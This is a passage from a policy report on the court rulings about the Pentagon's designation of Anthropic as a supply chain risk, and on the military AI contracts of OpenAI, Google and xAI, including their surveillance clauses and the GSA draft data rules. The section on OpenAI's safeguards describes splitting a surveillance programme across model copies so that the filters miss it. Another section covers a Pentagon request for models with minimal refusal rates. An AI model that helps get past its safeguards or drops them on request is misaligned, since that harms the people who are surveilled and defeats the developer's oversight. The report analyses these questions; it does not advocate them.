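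Under these definitions, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it shapes what the model will do, and denies a function if the model or the contract rules out a use the Pentagon wants. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but Bot Mutiny quotes their view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic objected that it has no kill switch and cannot access a deployed model. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. The Pentagon cannot keep an old model for ever, so it will eventually need one trained with Anthropic's views in mind. At the hearing in May, Katsas had already suggested setting aside the kill switch and the "crazy rhetoric". He said the remaining issue was that the model is unpredictable.

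The power this reasoning describes is real, but every developer has it. OpenAI and Google also train each new version of their models, and their models are also unpredictable. Anthropic differed in that it had openly refused to support two uses. In practice, the majority allowed the Pentagon to treat a supplier as a risk because the supplier could shape its product and had said it would not serve every lawful purpose.

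The judges also accepted the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic completely. A narrower measure would have required the Pentagon to examine each possible use of Claude by each major contractor, and the judges wrote that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over that delay and expense.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "otherwise manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it. The list begins with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, so she took the phrase to mean further acts of the same kind, intentionally subversive and carried out by deception. In her view, Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She had said at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness."

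The wording partly supports each side. Two points favour the majority. Congress put "maliciously" before only one verb in the list, and a person can extract data without malice, which suggests the law does not always require a bad motive. Congress also wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010.

If "manipulate" means only skilful control, every software company manipulates its own product. If "deny" means declining to allow something, even an ordinary licence that limits a program to 500 users could count as denial. The law would then depend almost entirely on the defence secretary's judgement of what national security requires, which judges are reluctant to question. Henderson's reading avoids this result and fits the purpose of a law about tampering. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly argues that the majority relied on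 a dictionary although Congress's own words point to different threats.

Henderson also said that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

### Where the courts really conflict

The different statutes explain only part of the split between the two courts. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in the 2010 law. But the courts also disagreed about the Constitution, which is the same in both.

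The majority accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. The judges had leaned this way since April, when they wrote in an order that Anthropic's refusal was the "impetus" for the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order.

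Hegseth's ultimatum is good evidence for the majority's view. He told Anthropic to accept the term by Friday or face a designation, which suggests that accepting would have prevented the designation. The best evidence for Lin's view is how far the government then went. The Pentagon did not need to cut Anthropic off from the Treasury, or from every company that sells to the military, to protect its own networks.

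Both judgements about motive may be partly right. The refusal may have triggered the exclusion from Pentagon systems, and anger at Anthropic's public statements may have made the wider punishment so severe. Lin was reviewing the president's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 law. That exclusion is much easier to explain without reference to speech.

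Lin also found no emergency that could justify acting before Anthropic had a chance to respond, whereas the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon needed to move quickly. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that an earlier hearing would not have helped Anthropic, because the company later received the supporting documents, replied to them and still lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June. That reasoning is open to doubt, because an official who has already announced a decision publicly has more reason to defend it than to reconsider it.

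### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably before all its judges. The company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

The request for the full court to rehear the case was still pending in late November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court reversed panels that had sided with the government. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

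After Lin's ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal. The government had already appealed her temporary order in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Bot Mutiny reports that WIRED expects years more litigation over both decisions. Unless a higher court intervenes, the designation under the 2018 law stays in force, while the one under the 2010 law does not.

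### What a supplier can still refuse

A company may still sell the Pentagon a model with a usage policy, and neither court found such a contract unlawful. But a supplier can no longer assume that the contract is all it could lose in a disagreement over its policy. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two limits for about two years, then treated the company's refusal to remove them as a reason to exclude it.

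Excluding a supplier also affects its other customers. Under the 2018-law designation, contractors may not use Anthropic's models in their work on Pentagon contracts, according to MeriTalk. Lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, which is more than the government has said it requires, as reported in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. In the California case, government lawyers told Lin that the designation under the 2010 law would not stop a contractor from using Claude for unrelated work, or even from writing military software with it under a general licence, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. A cautious contractor may still prefer not to test the limits of the designation under the 2018 law.

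Suppose a software company earns $10 million a year from the Pentagon and $200 million from firms that also sell to the Pentagon. If refusing a contract term costs it only the Pentagon's business, it loses $10 million a year. If a designation also leads to the loss of a quarter of its revenue from the other firms, it loses $60 million. A small company might give up its policy to avoid the larger loss, even if it expected to win in court several years later.

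Building the limit into the model instead of the contract would not protect a supplier, because the majority treated training as a form of manipulation. Relying on the contract alone is not safe either. Henderson warned that, under the majority's reading, any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable is certain to qualify as a risk. A developer could reduce its power to deny a use by giving the Pentagon the weights and the right to retrain them, but it would then give up most of its means of upholding the policy, and the Pentagon would still depend on it for the next version.

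Suppliers have more freedom to speak publicly than to refuse contract terms. Both courts treated Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety as protected speech, so a company can campaign for a law against autonomous weapons while it sells to the Pentagon. The legal risk is greatest when a company publicly explains why it will not sign. Lin considered such statements protected even during contract negotiations, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling still lets the Pentagon exclude the company for the refusal itself.

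Lin's decision limits what else the government can do. While it stands, officials cannot use the 2010 law against a supplier just because they find it arrogant or hard to trust, and the defence secretary cannot order every military contractor to boycott that supplier. A supplier that sells mainly to civilian agencies and private customers therefore has more room to keep a usage policy than one that depends on defence work.

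## The Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI, Google and xAI, which helped to replace Anthropic on the Pentagon's classified networks, had started with the same kind of contract as Anthropic. On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO) announced a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million with each of the four companies (CDAO, 2025). xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and makes the Grok models.

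The $200 million ceiling is a poor guide to what the Pentagon has paid. The Pentagon initially committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI, 1% of the ceiling, according to *HQ08832590012*, the award's entry in HigherGov's database of government contracts. At the end of March 2026 the entry still showed $2.0 million, although the agreement had by then expanded to classified networks. The Pentagon may have recorded other payments elsewhere.

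OpenAI and the Pentagon also described the work differently. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would help with administration, such as health care for service members, and with cyber defence, and promised that every use would follow its usage policies. The Pentagon mentioned "both warfighting and enterprise domains" in its notice of the award.

### What passes between the companies and the Pentagon

In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of these contracts, which it had sued to obtain. All four agreements contain an information-sharing provision, under which the companies give the Pentagon access to their best models, along with test results, risk forecasts and advice on strategy. In return, the Pentagon may give them benchmark datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. One stated aim is "iterative refinement of frontier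 AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

A developer can learn a lot from this exchange without training a model on military records. Suppose the Pentagon supplies a benchmark dataset, a set of test questions with correct answers. It contains 500 questions like the Tarsk case, in which a human source and a satellite image disagree, and the developer's model overlooks the disagreement in a third of them. The developer's staff can then write thousands of new examples about shipping firms or football crowds in which two sources disagree, and train the next model on those instead of the Pentagon's questions. The model improves at intelligence analysis. If the developer improves its general model this way, every customer benefits, including an adversary with an ordinary subscription.

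Developers can also use a military benchmark to choose between models. If a company trains 16 versions and keeps the one with the best score, that choice transfers at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information from the benchmark to the product. A hundred such choices transfer at most 400 bits, or about 50 characters of text. That is far too little to reproduce the HERON report, but it can still steer a model towards what the military wants.

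The briefings influence research through the people who hear them. An engineer who learns that decoys are the Pentagon's main difficulty may choose different research, and will still know this when working on the civilian product.

This kind of learning is much less likely to expose a source than training on classified reports, but a rule that forbade only training on military data would not stop it. The Intercept quotes no clause on whether the companies may train on the benchmark datasets themselves. Training on them would make the scores unreliable, because a model might have memorised the answers.

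The exchange may also have grown since 2025. Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions.

### How OpenAI reached its agreement

On Wednesday 25 February 2026, the day after Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, Emil Michael phoned Sam Altman. They agreed on a rough framework within a day, according to a New York Times account cited in Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*. OpenAI signed the deal on Friday, the day the government moved to exclude Anthropic.

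OpenAI published parts of the agreement on Saturday 28 February and announced additional terms on Monday 2 March. In between, Altman faced so much criticism that he conceded the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Nolan (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cites Axios' sources as saying that the new terms were still unsigned on 3 March.

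OpenAI has not released the full contract. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, first promised a fuller explanation, then told a critic she was not "obligated to share contract language with you", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). The public has only the excerpts OpenAI chose to publish and a heavily redacted version from the lawsuit.

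### Whether the clauses forbid anything lawful

OpenAI announced three red lines, and its agreement also allows the Pentagon to use the company's models "for all lawful purposes". Under those terms, a red line further restricts the Pentagon only if it forbids a use that would otherwise be legal.

| Published term | Rules it cites | Does it forbid anything lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes | Applicable law, operational requirements, safety and oversight protocols | No |
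| The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where the rules require human control | Law, regulation and Pentagon policy | Only what Pentagon policy forbids, and the Pentagon can change its policy |
| The system may not take other high-stakes decisions that need human approval | The same | The same |
| The Pentagon must test AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment | Directive 3000.09, in the version of 25 January 2023 | Possibly, if the Pentagon later drops its testing rule |
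| No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | Fourth Amendment, National Security Act, Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), Executive Order 12333 | Probably not |
| No domestic law enforcement, except where the law permits it | Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police | No |
| Added in March: no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | Fourth Amendment, National Security Act, FISA | Doubtful |
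| Added in March: no deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including with purchased data | The same | Probably, though a narrow reading would leave little of it |
| Announced in March: no use by the Pentagon's intelligence agencies without a new agreement | None | Yes, if it is binding |

The weapons clause is much weaker than the red line it is supposed to protect. OpenAI's red line is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", without exceptions. The clause applies only where other rules require human control, and no US law bans autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate. For example, the published clause would not forbid letting a missile battery fire on any launcher in a defined area without an officer approving each shot,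 if the Pentagon considered that appropriate.

OpenAI (2026) nevertheless told Amnesty International in a letter of 12 May that its agreement includes the red lines as well as the ban on illegal activity. The published text does not support this claim for weapons, though it could be true if the unpublished parts go further.

OpenAI also argues that later changes in the law cannot weaken the limits, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". This is plausible for Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites by date. The contract gives no date for the other laws or for the permission for all lawful purposes. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post whose writers consulted an expert in national security law, calls OpenAI's interpretation highly non-standard. Even if OpenAI is right about the directive, the dated clause guarantees only testing,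 not human control.

### Purchased data about Americans

The original surveillance clause had a serious gap, because US agencies may lawfully buy personal data that they would need a warrant to demand. Mulligan dismissed this concern, writing that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyse commercial data at scale. That was wrong. The Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' phone location data without a warrant, and told Senator Ron Wyden that its lawyers had approved it.

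An analyst could therefore have used purchased records to profile every resident of a city without clearly breaking the February terms. The only obstacle was the word "unconstrained", and EFF, a digital rights group, asked what the word meant "and according to whom".

The March addition explicitly mentions "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought this would be a welcome limit that went beyond current law, if both sides acted in good faith. Carson co-founded a political action committee that Anthropic partly funds, so his praise is more notable than his criticism.

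In remarks quoted in Zvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, he then imagined how an unscrupulous Pentagon lawyer might get round the addition. The lawyer would first argue that "surveillance" has its technical meaning in FISA, which covers intercepting communications but not analysing data the government has already bought. "Tracking" and "monitoring" are harder to avoid, but both suggest following somebody over time, so a single search for everyone who visited a mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York would arguably be neither.

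The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave another loophole. Intelligence agencies often collect Americans' data while gathering something else, and call this incidental. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were Americans, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans, yet the military could say it had not deliberately tracked any of them.

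On these readings, the March text still probably forbids some monitoring that the law allows. A programme to profile every resident of an American city, for example, is hard to describe as anything but deliberate monitoring. Sweeps that include Americans incidentally, and one-off searches of purchased data, may well remain allowed. Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the government would usually be the first and only interpreter of the text when it mattered.

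The Pentagon's agreement to the addition is puzzling. Days earlier, its talks with Anthropic had stalled largely over the analysis of bulk data on Americans, according to an account in The Atlantic that Understanding AI summarises. Michael complained that Anthropic's wording would have stopped Pentagon staff from searching LinkedIn. Perhaps the Pentagon's lawyers read OpenAI's wording as narrowly as Carson's imaginary lawyer did, or the quarrel with Anthropic was no longer mainly about wording.

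Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, offered two unflattering explanations for OpenAI's part in its Pentagon deal. The company might know that its red lines are empty, or it might understand the contract differently from how the Pentagon does. A State Department official wrote that the contract permits "all lawful use", according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon’s Deal With OpenAI* (2026).

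There is clearer evidence that the contract excludes intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Altman said the Pentagon had "affirmed" this exclusion, and that serving those agencies would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract. Carson doubted that the contract contained any such provision. But in May The New York Times reported that OpenAI's contract did not cover the NSA and that the agency would need a separate deal, which supports Altman's account. Laperruque's practical question remains open, because an intelligence agency might ask another part of the Pentagon to run a search for it.

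### Safeguards under OpenAI's control

OpenAI's best defence of the agreement is its technical safeguards, which it calls its "safety stack". OpenAI says it runs the models in the cloud with its own filters, which it can update, and can check for itself whether anyone crosses the red lines. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are to work alongside the users. OpenAI also refuses to supply a version without safety training.

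If this is accurate, OpenAI's filter can stop a forbidden use at the moment of the request, even if lawyers still disagree about the meaning of "tracking". Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and its monitor could not block them. Tillipman, who is critical of the deal overall, writes that the safety stack may be "the most meaningful protection available".

But the filters could conflict with the permission to use the model for all lawful purposes. Suppose an analyst asks the model to sort purchased location data, and OpenAI's filter blocks the request even though the Pentagon's lawyers consider it legal. OpenAI would cite its control of the safeguards, and the Pentagon would cite the permission. OpenAI has not published the clause that gives it this control. The Pentagon's preference is clear, because Hegseth told officials in his January memo to use models "free from usage policy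 constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

Altman told employees he hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also predicted that at least one rival, presumably xAI, would offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. OpenAI can therefore keep its filters most easily while its models are clearly better than Grok.

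OpenAI's control of the filters could also become a legal risk for the company. The government called Anthropic a danger partly because a supplier can alter its model, and OpenAI says it can change the safeguards on a system already in use. Under the D.C. Circuit's broad definition of "manipulate", the Pentagon could make much the same case against OpenAI if the two were in a dispute.

OpenAI is less convincing when it argues that running models only in the cloud rules out autonomous weapons because these would need a model on the device. Astral Codex Ten objects that a model in a data centre can steer a drone by radio, just as a distant pilot can. The delay would make remote control useless for intercepting a fast drone but might not matter when attacking a parked launcher. Jamming could break the connection, which is a good reason to put the model on the drone. Understanding AI adds that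 today's frontier models are too large and slow to make good weapon controllers, so the cloud-only clause probably matters less for now than the ones on surveillance.

A surveillance programme could also get past the filters by splitting the work among copies of the model. One might summarise a person's posts, a second might match a phone to an address, and a third might give the person a score. Each request would look like routine office work. An OpenAI engineer might notice the pattern, but would risk their career or even prosecution by objecting to a secret programme.

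The engineers' contract duties are also mainly practical. The amendment of 27 February lets OpenAI place the engineers with military commands and describes their job as helping government staff install and use the system. The government completely blacked out a section headed "System Oversight", which might contain the powers that OpenAI describes or give the Pentagon the final decision. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, which might include one.

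OpenAI wrote in February that it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. In a milder letter to Amnesty, it promised to "work with the Department to remediate" any violation. Ending the contract would come too late to prevent the misuse and would cut off every legitimate user. Tillipman adds that if the deal is an other transaction agreement, as the 2025 award was, the statute that governs ordinary contract disputes doesn't apply, and OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated.

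### Protests by staff and users

Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott by ChatGPT users helped make Claude the top app in Apple's App Store. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, described the guardrails in the company's contract as "not really operative except as window dressing". Dario Amodei called the deal "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an AI-first fighting force*.

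Altman answered his staff at a company meeting in early March, telling them, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical advice but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea.

Tillipman attributes the March additions to the public backlash, not to any formal legal review. The new terms on purchased data, probably the most valuable in the published text, came three days after the signing.

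Google's employees seem to have achieved less. Daily AI Bites, a minor news site, reports that hundreds of them, many from Google DeepMind, protested in the days before the Pentagon announced its agreements of 1 May. Google went ahead with its agreement, although a staff protest in 2018 had made it give up Project Maven.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One document from the lawsuit appears to contradict OpenAI's account of its safeguards. The document, an updated version of the 2025 agreement numbered P00003, requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", among other things, for the Pentagon. It defines these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

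OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that this was the final text. OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed the wording in a draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesman, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The Intercept has reasons for doubt. It had requested only final contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, shows that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 that day. The Justice Department lawyer handling the case first confirmed that the disputed document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days after that said the document was not the final version. The lawyer promised to send the correct one but gave no date.

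The signed paper is not conclusive, because the final P00003 could have had the same number but different wording. Agencies do sometimes release the wrong file. But neither side gave The Intercept the relevant page of the executed contract, and publishing it would be the easiest way to prove the denials. The government blacked out a section under the same heading in the later agreement of 27 February. Bliss's statement covers "active" contracts, so it would also be true if a later contract had replaced an earlier one that contained the phrase.

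Evans's account establishes that the Pentagon asked for the wording. It is less clear what the wording would have required, because "minimal" does not specify a number. Suppose military users make 1,000 requests a day and the ordinary model refuses 30, of which 28 are legitimate questions about explosives or enemy tactics and 2 cross a red line. A model that refused only those 2 could be said to have a minimal refusal rate, and it would fix the kind of excessive refusal that FitzGerald and colleagues found in general models. A model that refused nothing could also be said to have a minimal refusal rate, but it would have no trained safeguards left.

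Heidy Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". If so, the request conflicts with OpenAI's 28 February statement that it was "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards" for national security work. A contract could avoid the ambiguity by setting separate targets for legitimate requests and requests that cross a red line.

### The classified-network agreements of May 2026

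On 1 May the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies, including all three of Anthropic's rivals from July 2025, though xAI was by then part of SpaceX. In its official announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the Department of War praises developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities", which sounds like a reference to Anthropic's refusal.

Little about the terms is public beyond the permission for "lawful operational use". The Decoder presumes that the other seven companies accepted the same conditions as OpenAI, but this is a guess. OpenAI asked that every AI company be offered its terms, but that doesn't show that the others wanted the same safeguards or that the Pentagon gave them any. Identical terms would also make little sense for companies such as Oracle and AWS, which mainly rent out computers.

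Google's deal had become public earlier the same week. xAI had agreed in February to put Grok on classified systems. Understanding AI says xAI's deal "puts few restrictions on military use", so it may be the closest to the unrestricted contract that Hegseth's memo called for. Neither Google nor xAI is known to have published the clauses of its deal.

Warren asked the Pentagon whether the eight contracts were identical, how they differed from xAI's February deal, and whether any company had received narrower terms that Anthropic was never offered. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. The Pentagon said that contracting with all eight companies protected it from depending on one supplier. Warren cites a report that officials also hoped the deals would push Anthropic to accept the "any lawful use" term. Both motives are possible,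 because having eight other suppliers also gives the Pentagon less reason to compromise with Anthropic.

### The NSA's contract with Anthropic

The same month, Anthropic and the government were finalising a classified contract for the NSA that left out the disputed term "any lawful use", US officials told The New York Times, whose story The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. The contract was to include a provision keeping Anthropic's model away from Americans' data. The officials said the White House wanted the contract to be a template for other companies.

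Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the NSA to keep using Anthropic's Mythos model even though the Pentagon, which the NSA is part of, had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk two months earlier. She did so because of a shortage of computer chips. The classified networks lacked the Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips that the newest versions of ChatGPT needed, while Mythos could also run on the previous generation. This gave Anthropic a bargaining advantage at the NSA that it lacked elsewhere in the Pentagon.

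The officials also said that the limits have little effect on the intelligence agencies, since the law already restricts how the NSA and CIA gather information on Americans. The NSA also doesn't normally have to decide within seconds whether to fire a weapon, so the Pentagon can still argue that commanders need more freedom than analysts. But the contract undermines any claim that the government cannot work with a supplier that sets limits on surveillance. The Times reported that the contract was being prepared, and its account does not establish that anyone signed it.

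OpenAI may eventually sign a similar contract. Intelligence officials hoped Anthropic's would lead to one, and Mulligan had already said in March that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff use these models for unclassified work on the GenAI.mil portal. The portal offered only Google's Gemini until the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

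The military version of ChatGPT offers chat, file uploads, shared projects and custom assistants for repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms. The Pentagon intends it for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A mistake in a travel claim does far less harm than one in a target file, so such paperwork is a sensible place to learn how the models fail.

The Pentagon said that by May, 1.3 million people had used the portal and entered "tens of millions of prompts" in five months. If that means 20 to 90 million, the average user entered 3 to 14 prompts a month. Some people probably rely on it every day, and many others tried it once or twice. Staff had also created hundreds of thousands of agents, but the Pentagon did not say how many were still in use.

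There is little evidence of what users think. DefenseScoop found mixed reactions in the portal's first weeks. The official who found Claude far more useful at home was describing government systems in general. On those systems, restrictions on connecting a model to other software can matter more than which model is used.

The Pentagon claims that the portal has cut "many tasks from months to days" but names none of them. Warren objects that the Pentagon's announcement cited only usage as evidence of success. The Pentagon could test whether the portal saves time by giving similar staff the same tasks with and without it, then comparing the errors made and the hours spent, including time spent correcting the model's mistakes.

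## Who owns government data, and what law says about military use

OpenAI, Google and xAI each negotiated their own agreements with the Pentagon, and the public has seen only parts of them. A rule covering many contracts could settle who owns the data and the tuned models, instead of leaving it to each negotiation. The most detailed attempt so far comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts open to the whole US government. Congress and the White House have concentrated instead on the security and testing of military AI and on autonomous weapons.

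### Two drafts of one clause

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is a draft contract clause, standard text that officials would insert into every contract of a certain type. The March draft covered all AI systems. After complaints from industry, GSA published a revised draft in June that covers only language models that process government data. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) compare the two drafts in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* and note that the second also exempts models built into common products such as word processors.

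| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | The government owns both | The same, but a company keeps its own reference material |
| Training on government data | Banned, including to improve models for other customers | Still banned, along with selling the data or passing it to unauthorised parties |
| Tuned models | The government owns them, and the company keeps its base model | The same, but the company need not disclose weights or trade secrets |
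| The government's licence to use the system | "Any lawful Government purpose" | Only the purposes and work defined in the contract or order |
| The vendor's own policies | The system may not refuse a request because of them | Largely unchanged |

Both drafts define government data broadly. If an analyst asked a model about the Tarsk warehouse, government data would include the HERON report, the question and the model's summary. The March draft also includes logs, except for technical records, such as processing times, that reveal nothing about the work.

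The training ban in the March draft is best read as allowing a company to tune a model for an agency if the contract requires it, but not to use the agency's data to improve a model for anyone else. The draft lists "training, fine-tuning, or otherwise improving" a model among the prohibited uses of government data, but it also gives the government ownership of models fine-tuned under the contract, so GSA clearly expected some tuning.

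The March draft also lets the agency and the company agree to revise its data provisions for an individual order, so the training ban is a default they can change.

Under the March draft, the ban covers more than training on documents, since a benchmark that the government uses to assess a model also counts as government data. A developer that used the benchmark to choose between versions of its next commercial model would be "otherwise improving" a model with it, even without training on the questions. The government may share its results so that a company can fix faults, but that permission does not cover building a better product for other customers.

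Both drafts even forbid companies from using government data to inform their business strategy, which would be very hard to enforce against an engineer who remembers which questions the model got wrong.

### From "any lawful purpose" to the scope of work

GSA retreated furthest on the licence. The March wording resembled the "any lawful use" term that Defense Secretary Hegseth had ordered for Pentagon contracts in January. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes the replacement, a licence "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order.

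If an agency ordered a model to summarise aircraft maintenance reports, the March draft would have let it use the same model to profile the residents of a city, provided no law forbade it. The June draft would require a new order, so a developer could keep its model out of surveillance by declining that order. This protection depends on how precisely the agency describes the work, and an order for "intelligence analysis" would exclude very little.

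GSA kept its rule that a system may not refuse to produce an answer because of the company's "discretionary policies", though the company does not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. For example, a separate filter that blocked a lawful request for violating OpenAI's usage policy would break the rule, but OpenAI would not have to change a model that refused the request because of its training.

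A developer that wants to keep a limit therefore has a reason to train it into the model's weights, where the customer will find it hardest to inspect or remove. This is an odd result for a clause meant to give the government control, especially since a federal appeals court has accepted a developer's power to shape its model through training as grounds for excluding the developer.

The clause would also make it harder for a developer to discover misuse. The March draft lets the company's staff read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. The June draft calls for automated controls that prevent staff from seeing the content at all, including audit logs that record activity without capturing the data. Those controls would protect HERON from employees who might look at its data without needing to, but they would also hide a forbidden surveillance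 programme from the developer.

### Whether the clause binds the Pentagon

The June text is a draft and binds nobody until GSA adopts it. The official notice, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until 3 August and left open whether GSA would then start a formal rulemaking or use a deviation, which is a quicker way for an agency to depart from the standard regulations. GSA had planned to add the March version to its main supply contracts that spring, but held it back when companies asked for more time to comment, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

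Industry groups still had objections in August. PSC, an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but asked GSA to narrow the ownership terms as well (PSC, 2026). BSA, which represents software companies, wanted GSA to change how the clause divides ownership and licensing rights, and to exclude retrieval systems and knowledge bases from the clause.

Much of the remaining dispute concerns companies that never sign a contract with the government. The June draft creates separate duties for the companies that train, host, configure or deliver a model, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). In the 2024 arrangement for Claude, Anthropic trained the model, AWS hosted it, and Palantir did most of the remaining work. The company holding the contract would have to pass the relevant duties on to each of the others or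 obtain their written assurance that they comply.

That could work where the companies already have contracts with one another. But a contractor that downloads Llama cannot easily make Meta accept duties over data Meta will never receive, and PSC calls these obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

Even if finalised, the clause would cover only part of what the Pentagon buys. Letson and colleagues expect it to apply to GSA's government-wide contracts. It would then apply when a Pentagon office ordered a model through one of those contracts, but contracts that the Pentagon signs itself follow the Pentagon's own acquisition rules. The clause also would not apply to other transaction agreements, such as the Pentagon's 2025 awards to OpenAI and Anthropic, unless the parties copied its terms.

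### The Pentagon's approach to intellectual property

GSA wants to own the tuned model, whereas the Pentagon's ordinary software rules usually leave ownership with the company and give the government a licence. How much the licence allows depends largely on who paid for the work. If the government paid for everything, it can generally use the software as it likes and let others do the same. If both sides paid, the government can at first use the software and share it with other contractors only for government purposes. If the company paid for everything, the government's rights are much narrower. For commercial software, the Pentagon normally accepts the licence other customers get, provided the terms are lawful and meet its needs.

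In August 2025, the Pentagon issued guidance on intellectual property in AI. Such guidance can help officials decide what to negotiate for, but it does not amend the regulations or a signed contract.

Tuned models fit these categories badly because their weights come from two rounds of training with different funders. Suppose a company spent $500 million of its own money on a base model and the Pentagon paid $2 million to tune it. If lawyers treat the tuned model as a single piece of software, both sides paid for it. If they treat the tuning as separate, the government paid for all of the tuning and gets the broadest rights in it.

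The rules allow lawyers to divide software into parts that can be separated in practice. An add-on such as an adapter is easy to divide from the base model because it is a separate file. Full fine-tuning, however, changes the original weights. If a weight changes from 0.4120 to 0.4137, the government has paid only for the difference of 0.0017, but the model needs the whole number to work.

### One model tuned on military images

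Suppose the Army gives a company 20,000 satellite images of missile launchers, each labelled loaded, empty or fake. The company tunes its commercial model on 18,000 of them and keeps the other 2,000 as a test set. The Army pays for the tuning, and the contract contains no special terms on ownership.

| | Under the GSA drafts | Under an ordinary Pentagon contract | What the company may reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
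| Base weights | The company owns them | The company owns them | Everything |
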